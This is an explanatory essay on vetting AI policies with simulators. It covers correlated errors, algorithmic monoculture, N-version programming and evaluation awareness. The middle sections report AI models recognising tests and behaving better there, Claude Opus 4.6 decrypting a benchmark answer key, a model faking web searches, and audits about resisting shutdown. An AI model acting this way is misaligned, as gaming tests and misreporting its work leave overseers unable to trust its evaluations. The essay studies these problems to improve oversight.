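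The same researchers built an artificial version of the real problem of assigning refugees to 43 places so that more of them find work. They designed it so that no assignment could beat a random one. Predictive models that filled in the missing outcomes, much as a simulator does, still showed employment gains of around 60%. Training a second model on separate data to score the assignment does not reliably remove the bias, because both models can err in the same way. Of 55 papers they surveyed in the journal *Management Science*, 53 evaluated policies with a model of this kind, and 35 used the same model to choose the policy and to evaluate it.

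A policy with an inflated score can still be useful. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, the developers of one refugee-matching method produced new estimates without a predictive model, and these did show gains. Such estimates use only the cases in which the original, randomised decision matched the new policy's choice. This is difficult for a policy that makes hundreds of decisions in a row, because the original decisions would very rarely match all of its choices.

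If the error lies in the glucose equations, a regulator who retests the winning insulin policy on new virtual patients in the same simulator would again get about 80.6%. A second simulator with unrelated errors would give about 75.3%. If its errors had a correlation of 0.5 with those of the first, the second simulator would give about 78%, right at the threshold. Revising a policy after each simulated result, as developers in the diabetes consortium did, is also a form of selection.

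Selection can also make policies from different developers more alike. If simulated drivers are too willing to give way, policies that merge aggressively will score well. Ten developers who choose policies by their scores in that simulator may all choose aggressive ones, even if none of them looked for the flaw. If each developer used a different simulator, their policies would be more likely to have different weaknesses.

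### Losing disagreement as a warning

With a single simulator, a false approval looks the same as a correct one. Suppose 20% of submitted policies are unsafe, and a simulator passes every safe policy and 10% of unsafe ones. A policy that passes then has a 2.4% chance of being unsafe. Passing a second simulator with the same error rate but independent errors lowers that chance to 0.25%, while passing a copy of the first leaves it at 2.4% because the copy makes the same errors.

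Two independent simulators give conflicting verdicts on an unsafe policy 18% of the time, and both pass it 1% of the time. So when at least one is wrong, their verdicts conflict in about 95% of cases. A regulator could investigate the conflict without knowing which simulator was right.

Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* makes a similar point about AI agents that check each other's work. If the agents share a weakness, their joint failure looks like corroboration. The institute suggests treating unanimous agreement in new or ambiguous situations as a possible warning sign. Agreement between simulators is hard to treat as a warning sign, because good simulators will also agree about a safe policy.

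A test with known answers is more useful. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a report by the same institute, proposes giving a group of fraud-detection agents both familiar and new kinds of fraud and comparing how often they disagree on each. Regulators could similarly run policies with known faults through each simulator. If every simulator passes the same faulty policy, their agreement on other policies is weaker evidence of safety.

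### Algorithmic monoculture

Algorithmic monoculture is researchers' term for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The usual worry, as in the ten-policy example, is that one failure will affect them all, just as a single disease can destroy a uniform crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that a shared algorithm can do harm even without such a failure.

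In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, one after the other in random order. Each firm can use its own ranking of the candidates or a more accurate ranking from a shared algorithm. Sometimes each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two hires are worse in total than if both had used their own rankings. If both use the algorithm, the second firm may have to settle for the algorithm's second choice, whereas its own ranking would have given it a fresh assessment of the remaining candidates.

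The loss from sharing a ranking is often small. It is about 4% in one example with three candidates, and in another with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. The loss depends on the kind of error in the rankings. Under Plackett-Luce, a standard statistical model, sharing has no effect. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there.

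The theorem does not carry over directly to vetting, because it depends on competition for the same candidates. When one firm hires someone, the other can't, but a regulator can approve any number of policies. The theorem is more relevant to an organisation that wants two policies, such as a main insulin controller and a backup. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, under one of their conditions, a committee hiring two people should hire the top candidate from one ranking and choose the second from an independent ranking. By the same reasoning, it could be better to choose the backup policy in a different simulator, which would also make the two policies less likely to share a blind spot.

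Diversity can also reduce accuracy. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated hiring markets in which firms used language models to rank real résumés. In these markets, firms did worst at hiring the best applicants when they all used one randomly chosen model. They did best when each used a recent model from one of five companies, even though those models shared more errors than randomly chosen models. If simulators behave similarly, adding several poor ones to a good one could make decisions worse.

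### Correlated errors among language models

Evidence about language models applies directly to simulators that use them to play colleagues or judge the results. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

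The study also used some of the models to judge the others. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. In a simulator, this kind of error could lead to false approvals even if the rest of the simulation were realistic.

However, this measure of agreement covers only questions that both models got wrong, so a regulator can't use it to work out how often a second model would have caught the first one's mistake. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a more suitable measure, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer when at least one of them is wrong.

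Other results also suggest that models share errors, but they need careful interpretation. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Shared errors explain part of this gap, but a vote that includes weaker models could score below the best model even without them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies. Some of that correlation is automatic, because every model's error is its forecast minus the same outcome, so even two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors.

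The amount of excess agreement also depends on how much agreement the analyst expects from independent models, since some questions are hard for every model and some wrong answers are especially tempting. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found that estimates of monoculture can virtually disappear depending on such assumptions. There is good evidence that using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent errors, but the size of the problem is uncertain. That evidence also has little bearing on glucose equations or vehicle dynamics, so how far separately built simulators share errors needs to be studied directly.

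### Shared failure modes among safety methods

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask the same question about methods for making AI systems safe. Developers often combine several imperfect methods in the hope that one will work where another fails. If ten methods each fail independently with probability 0.1, the probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail in the same circumstances, that probability is 0.1, and nine of the ten methods add no protection.

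The paper compares seven methods against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the methods are easy to add to current training: rewarding a model according to human ratings, rewarding it according to another AI system's ratings, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. Dung and Mai judge all three vulnerable to the same five conditions, including a model that pretends to share its developers' goals and tasks whose results are as hard to check as to produce. Combining the three would therefore add less protection than combining three methods that fail under different conditions.

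Some other combinations look better. Training models to debate each other in front of a human judge could expose a deceptive model, and altering a model's internal representations could work even if the debaters colluded. Between them, these two methods avoid almost all of the seven conditions. But like all but one of the methods, both are vulnerable to models that behave well in training and generalise badly to new situations.

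These are two researchers' judgments, not measured failure rates, and they call the analysis exploratory. It is also inconsistent in places. In the table, they rate a method that breaks tasks into smaller parts as safe from deception and collusion, but in the text they say it may be prone to both. The paper sets safety evaluations aside, so it provides no direct evidence about simulators, but its method would transfer easily to them. A regulator could list the known hazards in a field and mark which simulators represent each one. For insulin dosing, exercise would be marked for the OHSU simulator but not for UVA/Padova. Such a list can't include hazards nobody has thought of, which are the ones every simulator is most likely to miss.

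## Whether AI systems can recognise a standard simulator

Even when a simulator includes a hazard, it can lead a regulator to approve an unsafe policy if the policy behaves better in the simulator than outside it. This requires the simulator to differ from reality in some way that the policy responds to. Most research on this concerns language models, where the ability to tell a test from real use is called evaluation awareness.

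Suppose an office agent misbehaves in 2% of real cases, recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 10% of tests can reveal the misbehaviour, so the tester measures 2% × 0.1 = 0.2%. A regulator with a limit of 0.5% would approve the agent. In general, let r be the real rate of misbehaviour, d the share of tests the agent recognises, and a the share of misbehaviour that recognition prevents. Then:

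measured rate = r × (1 − d × a)

Recognition can also reverse the ranking of two agents. A second agent that misbehaves in 1% of real cases but recognises only half of the tests would score 0.5% and look worse than the first. The formula also assumes that agents recognise dangerous and harmless scenarios equally often. If they recognise the dangerous ones more often, the measured rate will be even lower.

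### Avida and Volkswagen

A policy doesn't need language to exploit a recognisable test. In Avida, a system for studying evolution, self-copying programs compete for space and earn extra processor time by performing simple calculations on the inputs they receive. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, wanted to stop the programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, he ran the mutant alone in a test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. As Lehman, Clune and colleagues recount in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), Ofria had been using the same inputs in every test. The programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so the test failed to detect the faster ones.

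Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the inputs in the normal environment. This helped, but copying rates kept rising, because the organisms evolved to perform the rewarded calculations only some of the time. An organism that performed them half of the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and still gained speed half of the time afterwards. Randomising the inputs made the test hard to recognise, but a single run was still unreliable. Ten runs per mutant would have cut the organism's chance of passing to about 1 in 1,000. Ofria eventually tracked copying rates in the main population and deleted any organism that outpaced its ancestors.

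Volkswagen engineers deliberately programmed cars to recognise an emissions test. Regulators measured emissions in a laboratory while the car followed a published schedule of speeds. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of September 2015, the software detected the test from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. It ran the full emission controls only during the test, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. A second laboratory using the same schedule would have found nothing wrong. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment.

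The Avida organisms evolved to cheat without anyone designing them to, because the test punished fast copying while the normal environment rewarded it. A driving policy trained entirely in a simulator is under no such pressure, because nothing rewards it for driving differently on the road, even if rendered images look quite different from real ones. The risk of cheating is greater if developers also train the policy on real results, such as trip times, and use a fixed simulator to screen out unsafe versions.

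### What gives a simulator away

For language models, the most obvious cue is format. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. GPT-5.2's written reasoning relied mostly on features such as exam-style questions and requests to produce a file called solution.py.

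Larger models use a wider range of cues. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) had six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters classify prompts as tests or real use and explain their answers. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, format and artificial details such as mock websites made up over 90% of the reasons. At around 12 billion parameters, that share fell to about 60%, while memory of known benchmarks and reasoning about the prompt's purpose rose to about 35%. Rewriting prompts to remove telltale wording changed the verdict from test to real use in 54% of cases on average for the three smallest models, and in 42.5% for the other three. The reasons the models gave may not be what determined their answers, and all six models are far smaller than the leading ones.

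Memorisation is a particular risk for a standard simulator, because wider use puts more of its scenarios, code and results into public text, and so into training data. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes an extreme case of a model recognising a test. Claude Opus 4.6 was given BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 hard web-search questions. On two of them, after ordinary searching had failed, it inferred that it was being tested, worked out which test it was and decrypted the answer key. It tried to do the same on 16 other questions.

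Developers can limit memorisation by keeping scenarios secret or replacing them regularly, but knowledge of how tests are designed may be enough to improve a model's score. Heidari and colleagues describe an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues (2026), who trained models on invented documents about the design of evaluations. The models then scored better on safety tests, without mentioning that they were being tested.

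A simulator can also repeat small artefacts that have nothing to do with the scenario. If one language model plays every customer, its style will recur in every test, and style affects recognition. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had six models score real conversations with each of the six on how much they resembled tests. All the judges found conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like. The identity of the model that wrote the responses explained 11.25% of the variation in scores.

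### How well models detect tests

For their main measurement, Li and colleagues collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions. Twelve models read each transcript and answered up to five questions about it, such as whether its purpose was to get a task done or to measure performance. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. Li and colleagues chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that worked well for one could work poorly for another.

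They report the results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen real transcript. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested scored higher than the company's older ones.

These figures don't directly give the share of tests a model recognises, which also depends on how readily it calls something a test. If a model's scores for tests and for real transcripts are both normally distributed with the same spread, a model with an AUROC of 0.89 that mistakes 5% of real transcripts for tests will recognise about 54% of tests. To recognise 90%, it would have to mistake about a third of real transcripts for tests. With an AUROC of 0.76 and the same 5%, a model would recognise only 26% of tests.

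Williams and colleagues found a much sharper separation. GPT-5.2 labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts as tests in every category of traditional test, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. One possible reason for the difference is that many of Li and colleagues' real transcripts were coding sessions, which look more like tests than ordinary chat does.

Some apparent detection is only sensitivity to format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 openly available models and found a best AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. When test-like and casual formats both occurred in tests and in real use, the best score fell to 0.622, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.644 to 0.491, no better than guessing. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* reports the same problem with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's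 internal activity. A less test-like format may therefore be enough to disguise a simulator from small models, but Singh and Chaudhary's results suggest that this will be harder with larger ones.

Asking a model directly whether it is being tested probably overestimates how often it notices a test unprompted. Li and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound, but that bound holds only if the models answer honestly.

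### Saying so and acting on it

Testers often search a model's written reasoning for remarks such as "this appears to be a test". But a model can recognise a test without writing such a remark, and can write one without changing its behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) argues for treating recognition, statement and behaviour separately.

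Heidari and colleagues compared the first two in six open models. In every model, a probe separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet when the models answered prompts from an honesty test, a judge model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of the outputs. The probe's score for a prompt correlated only weakly (below 0.19) with whether the output mentioned a test.

However, the 93.9% figure depends heavily on the judge's instructions. Heidari and colleagues' main scale ran from 0 to 3, and they told the judge to choose the lower score when in doubt. When they used a scale from 0 to 100, the judge scored 57% to 67% of outputs from the fully trained Olmo models above zero, compared with 3% to 6% on the main scale. The correlation with the probe was weak on both scales.

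A model's remarks about being in a test may have little effect on what it does. Heidari and colleagues summarise a study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026), who compared the answers of open reasoning models with and without such remarks, and also inserted remarks into the models' reasoning. The remarks had limited effects in both cases. But a model could recognise a test and act on that without saying so, and its answers would then be the same with or without a remark. The result is therefore good evidence that the remarks matter little in the models tested, but weaker evidence that recognition itself matters little.

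Other experiments found larger effects. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites Schoen and colleagues (2025), who found that adding or removing models' reasoning about being in a test changed how often they took covert actions. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed features inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more. Those features may also do other things, so reduced awareness may not explain all of the extra misbehaviour.

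The direction of the effect varies too. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests in different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. On those averages, an announced test would have slightly overstated harmful compliance in situations labelled as real. Li and colleagues point out that a model may also behave worse in a test because it infers that its actions have no consequences, which could lead to a false rejection.

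Hints of oversight are not always decisive either. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) varied 12 features of 11 simulated environments across 23 models. The changes with the largest effects on unsanctioned behaviour included giving the model a goal and telling it to act independently, but not implying that humans would review its actions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) trained two small models on harmful advice and found that their behaviour changed at least as much on the questions that looked most like tests as on the others.

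The value of a in the formula therefore seems to vary widely between models and between kinds of misbehaviour. In the opening example, where the real rate is 2%, the measured rate would be 1.8% if recognition prevented only a tenth of the misbehaviour and 0.2% if it prevented all of it. A tester who doesn't know a can't tell which applies, and that uncertainty alone can make a test unusable. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was in a test.

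### Petri as a shared simulator

Petri is an open-source tool for testing language models that Anthropic released in October 2025. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute used an early version in its own testing of Sonnet 4.5. Petri starts from a short instruction describing a situation. An auditor model then plays the user, invents the results of any tools the tested model calls, and steers the conversation towards the behaviour of interest. A judge model scores the transcript. The conversations differ from run to run, but anyone who uses the standard instructions and the same auditor model gets many of the same themes and mannerisms.

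Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) made two changes to make its tests harder to recognise. A second model now checks each of the auditor's moves and sends it back for revision if it looks unrealistic. Anthropic also rewrote the instructions, adding specific names and places and removing language that implied a lack of oversight. For Claude models, the check alone reduced evaluation awareness by a median of 37.2%, the new instructions alone by 21.7%, and the two together by 47.3%.

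Even this reduction would leave a serious bias in the opening example. A 47.3% cut would lower recognition from 90% to about 47%, raising the measured rate from 0.2% to 1.05%, still only about half the real rate. Anthropic tuned the changes to reduce awareness that models stated openly, and has no firm evidence of how much the changes reduce unstated awareness.

To make the scenarios more realistic, Anthropic made the opportunities for misbehaviour less conspicuous by having them appear later and surrounding them with mundane material. Several models then took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, probably because some of them missed the opportunity. A run in which the model misses the opportunity gives no evidence about whether the model is safe, as with office agents that never reach the hazard.

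Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. To measure realism, they showed a judge model one audit and one real coding session and asked which was real. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would choose the audit half of the time. In scenarios that tempted the model being tested to cheat on an impossible coding task, the real materials raised the rate at which the judge chose the audit from 4.6% to 32.8%.

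Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not cheat significantly more or less often in the more realistic audits. Perhaps recognition had little effect on this kind of cheating, or perhaps the audits were still too easy to recognise. Kissane and colleagues suggest that models might change their behaviour only when they are almost certain which situation they are in.

Realistic materials helped much less when the scenario itself was suspicious. In one audit, the tested model learned that it was about to be shut down and had a chance to prevent it. With real materials, the judge still almost never mistook the audit for real use. Rewriting the scenario raised that rate to 15.0%, and adding the real materials as well raised it only to 19.3%. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports a similar limit in audits for flattery. Making individual messages more natural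 did not make whole conversations harder to identify as audits, because the harmful subject and unnatural structure were still recognisable.

Anthropic distinguishes between cues from the environment, such as inconsistent tool results, and cues from the task, such as giving a model unusual authority. Testers can fix the first kind, but the second is often what makes the scenario a useful test. Real emergencies can look artificial too, and Kissane and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated real conversations about harmful subjects as less realistic than ordinary ones. A model that behaves well whenever it thinks it is being tested will also behave well in real cases it mistakes for tests, which narrows the gap between its test results and its real behaviour. Suppose such a model recognises 90% of tests and mistakes half of real dangerous cases for tests. Testing then understates its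 real rate of misbehaviour by a factor of five, compared with a factor of ten if it never mistook real cases for tests.

Dish, a later add-on, runs Petri's tests with the system prompt and surrounding software that the model uses in deployment. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so the tool no longer belongs to a company whose models it tests.

### Simulating deployment with real conversations

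Williams and colleagues avoid much of the artificiality by starting from real conversations. They take a recent ChatGPT conversation, remove identifying information, cut it off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next response. Other models check the responses for misbehaviour. Because the sample is random, the share of bad responses is a direct forecast of the rate after release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026.

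The researchers compared evaluation awareness in real conversations, simulated deployment and traditional tests. All three rates in the simulated deployment were within 2.6 times the corresponding rates in real use, which gives the upper limits in the third column:

| Measure for GPT-5.2 | Real use | Simulated deployment, at most | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels the transcript a test when asked | 5.38% | 14% | 98.9–100% |
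| States that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.05% | 1.2–26.8%, alignment tests only |
| Reasons about how it is overseen | 0.12% | 0.3% | 0.84–76% |

In the worst case, GPT-5.2 would behave perfectly whenever it would label a transcript a test. Based on the first row, traditional tests would then understate its real rate of misbehaviour at least 86-fold, while the simulated deployment would understate it by about 9% at most.

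However, the comparison used GPT-5.2 for the original conversations and the new responses. In practice, a new model would continue conversations begun by an older one, and the older model's style might be a cue. Li and colleagues found that differences in style between models still affected recognition after they had replaced the last nine messages.

The simulation's forecasts of misbehaviour were useful but uneven. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half between releases, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 84% of cases. But for GPT-5.4 it was no better on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would pretend to search the web while using the browser as a calculator in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest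 errors to differences between the simulated and real software. Such differences could mislead a tester even if the model never suspected a test.

Agents are harder to simulate because their actions change files and other systems. For internal coding work at OpenAI, researchers had a language model imitate the tools and gave it access to the original codebase, records of past tool calls and read-only network services. When a judge had to identify the real session in a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without these aids. Simulations can still miss rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

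This realism is difficult to combine with a common standard because each developer has its own private conversations. A regulator comparing two companies' models would again face different test conditions. Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that anyone could use to test any model. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Because WildChat is public, it can also end up in the training data of the models being tested.

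### When several simulators help

Adding simulators does little if they all look artificial. The traditional tests in OpenAI's comparison included public and private tests, chat and coding tasks, and tests of ability and alignment. GPT-5.2 recognised at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every category as tests, and the private tests were no harder to recognise than the public ones.

In the opening example, averaging the results of five simulators would still give 0.2% if the agent recognised each of them 90% of the time. Replacing one of them with a simulator the agent recognised only 14% of the time would help much more, because that simulator would show a rate of 1.7%. The tester would have to report that result separately, since the average of all five would be only about 0.5%.

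Diversity is more useful against cues that are specific to one simulator. A second set of inputs could have exposed the first Avida organisms, and an unfamiliar speed schedule might have caught Volkswagen's software. Similarly, a model that has memorised one benchmark may not recognise a new one with a different format and characters.

Testers can also run the same scenario in an artificial simulator and a realistic one to see whether recognition affects behaviour. If an agent misbehaves in 0.2% of runs in the artificial simulator and 1.7% in the realistic one, they have reason to suspect that recognition affects its behaviour, once they have checked that the realistic version didn't make the task harder. Equal rates are more ambiguous, because the agent may have recognised both simulators.

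## How independent separately built simulators are

In the example of the ten driving policies, requiring a pass in a second simulator cut the risk of a false approval from 10% to 1%, assuming that the two simulators miss hazards independently. Having separate teams build the simulators without talking to each other may not make their misses independent. Software engineers have tried this approach since the 1970s under the name N-version programming, in which N teams write the same program from one specification and the system uses the majority's answer. Their results suggest that teams working apart share many of their mistakes.

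### Why separate teams miss the same hazards

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain why independent work doesn't produce independent failures. Their model describes programs that fail on certain inputs, but it applies equally well to simulators that miss certain hazards. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen team builds a simulator that misses hazard x. For that one hazard, two teams' results are independent, so both miss it with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all hazards, weighted by how often each occurs, gives:

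P(both miss) = E[θ²] = (E θ)² + Var θ

The first term is the result if the simulators missed hazards independently. The second is the variance of θ across hazards, which is zero only if all hazards are equally easy to miss.

Suppose 90% of hazards are easy, with a 1% chance that a simulator misses each one (θ = 0.01), and 10% are hard, with a 50% chance (θ = 0.5). One simulator misses 5.9% of hazards on average. If two simulators missed hazards independently, both would miss 0.35% of them. Under the model, both miss 2.5%, about seven times as many, because 85% of the hazards the first simulator misses are hard ones, which the second has an even chance of missing too.

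| Number of simulators | Hazards all of them miss | If they were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 0.35% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 0.02% |
| 5 | 0.31% | 0.00007% |

It takes five simulators to reduce the risk as much as two independent ones would. After the second, each extra simulator only halves the remaining risk, because almost all the hazards still missed are hard to catch. No number of simulators will catch a hazard that nobody has thought of, because its θ is 1.

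The formula gives an average over all the teams that might have been chosen. A particular pair of simulators could share all of their blind spots or none, so a regulator with two specific simulators still needs to compare them.

### Making the teams use different methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that have to use different methods. Hazards that are hard to represent with method A may be easy with method B, so each method has its own θ:

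P(both miss) = E θA × E θB + Cov(θA, θB)

Unlike a variance, the covariance can be negative, in which case two simulators would do better than independent ones. In the example, suppose each method still finds 10% of hazards hard, but not necessarily the same 10%:

| Hard hazards the two methods have in common | Hazards both simulators miss |
|---|---|
| All | 2.5% |
| Half | 1.3% |
| None | 0.11% |

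Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, think a positive covariance is more likely in practice and see no way to justify assuming a negative one. A mixed pair should still beat a pair built by one method if both methods are about equally good. But they warn that the mixed pair can do worse overall if the second method is much worse than the first.

In this example, the second method could be quite bad and still be worth using. Suppose it produced a simulator that missed 20% of hazards, easy and hard alike. A pair with one simulator from each method would miss 1.2% of hazards, half as many as two simulators built by the first method. The second method would lose its advantage only if its simulator missed more than about 43% of hazards. This calculation excludes false rejections, which a crude simulator might cause more often.

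### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads radar points, checks 15 conditions (such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius), and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work, but could choose their own algorithms and reference books.

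Each program first had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out faults the programs had in common. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases. They counted a failure if a program crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from a reference program's, which had already been tested several million times.

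The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about 100 standard deviations above the roughly 126 expected if failures at the same rates were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Others checked for only one of the two angles, 0 and 180 degrees, at which three points lie on a line. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, not the specification, which they had corrected after an earlier experiment. Using students from two universities didn't prevent shared faults, since every identified shared fault involved programs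 from both.

Redundancy was still useful. On average, a single program failed in 0.07% of cases and a majority vote of three programs failed in 0.004%, a 17-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the majority vote would have failed in about 0.0001%. However, Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average doesn't guarantee much about any particular group.

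### The dispute over the experiment

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and three of his former students. They argued that the student programmers' process was too casual, the acceptance test too short and the task too small. In *Software Fault Tolerance*, Avizienis (1990) describes a stricter process, with rules for isolating the teams, protocols for communicating with them and explicit requirements for diversity. When his group had six programs written in six languages, it removed 82 faults before accepting them, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

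Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because two programs can fail on the same input through different faults. The UCLA group had not reported how often its programs failed together. Knight and Leveson also argued that the 64-page UCLA specification prescribed so many of the algorithms that the programs had little room to differ. A regulator who wants diverse simulators faces the same problem, because every detail in a common specification leaves the teams one less choice to make differently.

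The strongest reply to the critics came from a separate NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities. John Kelly, one of the critics, took part, and the development process was close to the one used at UCLA. These programs did not fail independently either, though majority votes among three programs again failed less often than single programs, in 0.02% of cases instead of 0.6%.

The critics were right that small student programs are an imperfect guide to industrial software, but this also applies to the UCLA experiments. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they had tested and did not claim that N-version programming was useless. Their result refutes the assumption that separate work guarantees independence, but it can't show how much the errors of two professionally built simulators would overlap.

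### Repeating the experiment with AI agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to 23 AI models running in five agent systems. Each model wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the 200-case test. Of these, 27 never failed in the million-case run, but two or more programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

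Changing the agent system or the language did little to stop programs from failing on the same inputs. Of the 158 pairs in which different agent systems wrote the two programs and both failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of the shared failures came from two conditions that require the smallest circle containing three points. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which is too large when the points form an obtuse triangle.

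Majority voting among three programs reduced average failures from 387 to 131 per million. But one program with 10,469 failures accounted for more than half of the average before voting. Voting works well against an outlier like that because the other two programs outvote it, but it fails when two of the three share a fault.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, broadened the test to 224 contest-style problems and twelve models, most of them well behind the best available in 2026. A vote among three programs delivered 27% of the improvement expected if their failures were independent when one model wrote all three, and 44% when at least two models were involved. The least correlated pair of models reached 59%. Mixing programming languages helped less, and varying the prompt barely mattered, even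 though one of the prompts asked for unconventional solutions.

Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, which suggests that separately built simulators may miss the same rare hazards. Different failures could also have the same cause. On one problem, 34 faulty programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, but most of these came from the same mistaken approach. Comparing outputs can therefore overstate how much the reasoning behind programs differs.

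### Shared ancestry in real simulators

Climate models are a closer comparison to the simulators used to vet AI policies, because they are simulators built by separate research centres. But *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (2020) notes, citing work by Knutti and colleagues, that centres share some components and code others in similar ways. Some of this similarity is harmless, since models should agree about well-understood physical processes. The danger comes from models treating poorly understood processes the same way.

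Shared code also makes it harder to check a result. Researchers who find a pattern in one generation of climate models often test it in the next, but that test is only partly independent if the centres have kept much of their old code. Independence can also differ between components. Many centres were developing new representations of clouds for the latest generation discussed in the paper, so the newer models provide a better test for clouds. Likewise, a later version of the UVA/Padova diabetes simulator should count as an independent check only on the parts its developers changed.

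One way to express this overlap is as an effective number of models. If n models have equally large errors, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, averaging the models reduces the error only as much as averaging this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

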